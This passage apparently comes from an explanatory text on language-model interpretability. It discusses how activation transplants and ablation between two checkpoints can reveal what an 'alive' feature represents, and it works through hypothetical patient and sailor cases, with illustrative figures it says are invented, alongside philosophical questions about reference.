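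They also argue that evidence can narrow a feature's meaning only to a set of interpretations that the available tests can't tell apart. A magnetised iron filing looks and weighs the same as an unmagnetised one, so it takes a magnet to tell them apart. Likewise, if sentiment and topic always change together in a set of texts, a method that learns from those texts can't separate them.

Lampinen and colleagues use a practical criterion for calling activity a representation. A researcher must be able to read the information from the activity reliably, and changing the activity must change behaviour in the expected way. On ordinary text, both "has a beating heart" and "is capable of consciousness" could meet this criterion as interpretations of A's "alive" feature. To choose between them, a researcher needs cases where only one of the two applies.

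### Transplanting the "alive" feature

A's readings for the ventilated patient and the bypass patient are 6.8 and 1.1, while B's are 0.9 and 6.3. The researcher gives B each passage, sets the feature to A's value, and records what B predicts next. The two checkpoints give nearly the same readings for undisputed cases, so their scales are close enough for this. The results depend on what B's later layers use the feature for:

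| Property the later layers use the feature for | Ventilated patient, raised from 0.9 to 6.8 | Bypass patient, lowered from 6.3 to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Having a beating heart | Little change, since the passage already implies a pulse | Little change, since the passage already says the heart has stopped |
| Being capable of consciousness | B expects the patient to wake and talk | B no longer expects the patient to wake after surgery |
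| Being legally alive | B expects officials to treat the patient as living | B expects a death certificate |
| Being described as alive | B expects the text to go on calling the patient alive | B expects the text to say that the patient has died |

If nothing changes, the later layers may be using the feature to represent heartbeat, or the transplant may have failed. A passage about someone found lying in a park, with no mention of a pulse, would help distinguish the two. If the later layers use the feature this way, increasing its activation should raise the probability B assigns to a passer-by finding a pulse.

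These transplants test B's later layers, so the researcher also has to intervene in A to learn how A uses the feature, for example by giving A's bypass patient B's reading of 6.3. If raising the feature makes both checkpoints predict that the patient will talk, its effects are similar in A and B, and the swapped readings come from a change in what activates it. If raising it makes A predict a pulse instead, the feature's effects have changed too.

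The disputed cases are also where a transplant is most likely to produce unnatural activity. B rarely combines a high "alive" reading with activity that indicates brain death, so the output might reflect the conflict between them. The researcher should make changes of the same size along random directions and try several wordings. If the transplant needs a learned map between the checkpoints, the researcher should keep it linear and train it only on undisputed passages. A map trained on disputed passages could learn to produce the expected result, as the connecting layer did with colours and digits.

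For the missing sailor, there is no difference in readings to transplant, but ablation can reveal the change. The probabilities below are invented:

| Prediction | A, before and after ablation | B, before and after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| The sailor will light a fire tonight | 0.70 → 0.25 | 0.70 → 0.66 |
| The pension office will make a payment | 0.40 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.08 |

The feature's direction and readings match at both checkpoints, and the predictions also match before the intervention. Only ablation shows that checkpoint A relies on the feature to predict what the sailor will do, while checkpoint B relies on it to predict what the office will do. Similarity scores and ordinary behavioural tests could both miss this change of role.

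Whether the feature's reference has also changed depends on a further premise. If how later layers use a feature determines what it stands for, the feature now stands for being legally alive. If reference depends on what training rewarded those layers for, the researcher also needs evidence from the training history, because an ablation shows only what the layers do now. Someone who thinks the feature keeps the reference it had at A can accept all the results and say B uses a feature for being alive to make poor predictions about pensions. A successful transplant doesn't remove the need for this premise. Every transplant of the "water" feature between the identical models on Earth and Twin Earth would work perfectly, but an externalist would still say the feature stands for H₂O in one and XYZ in the other.
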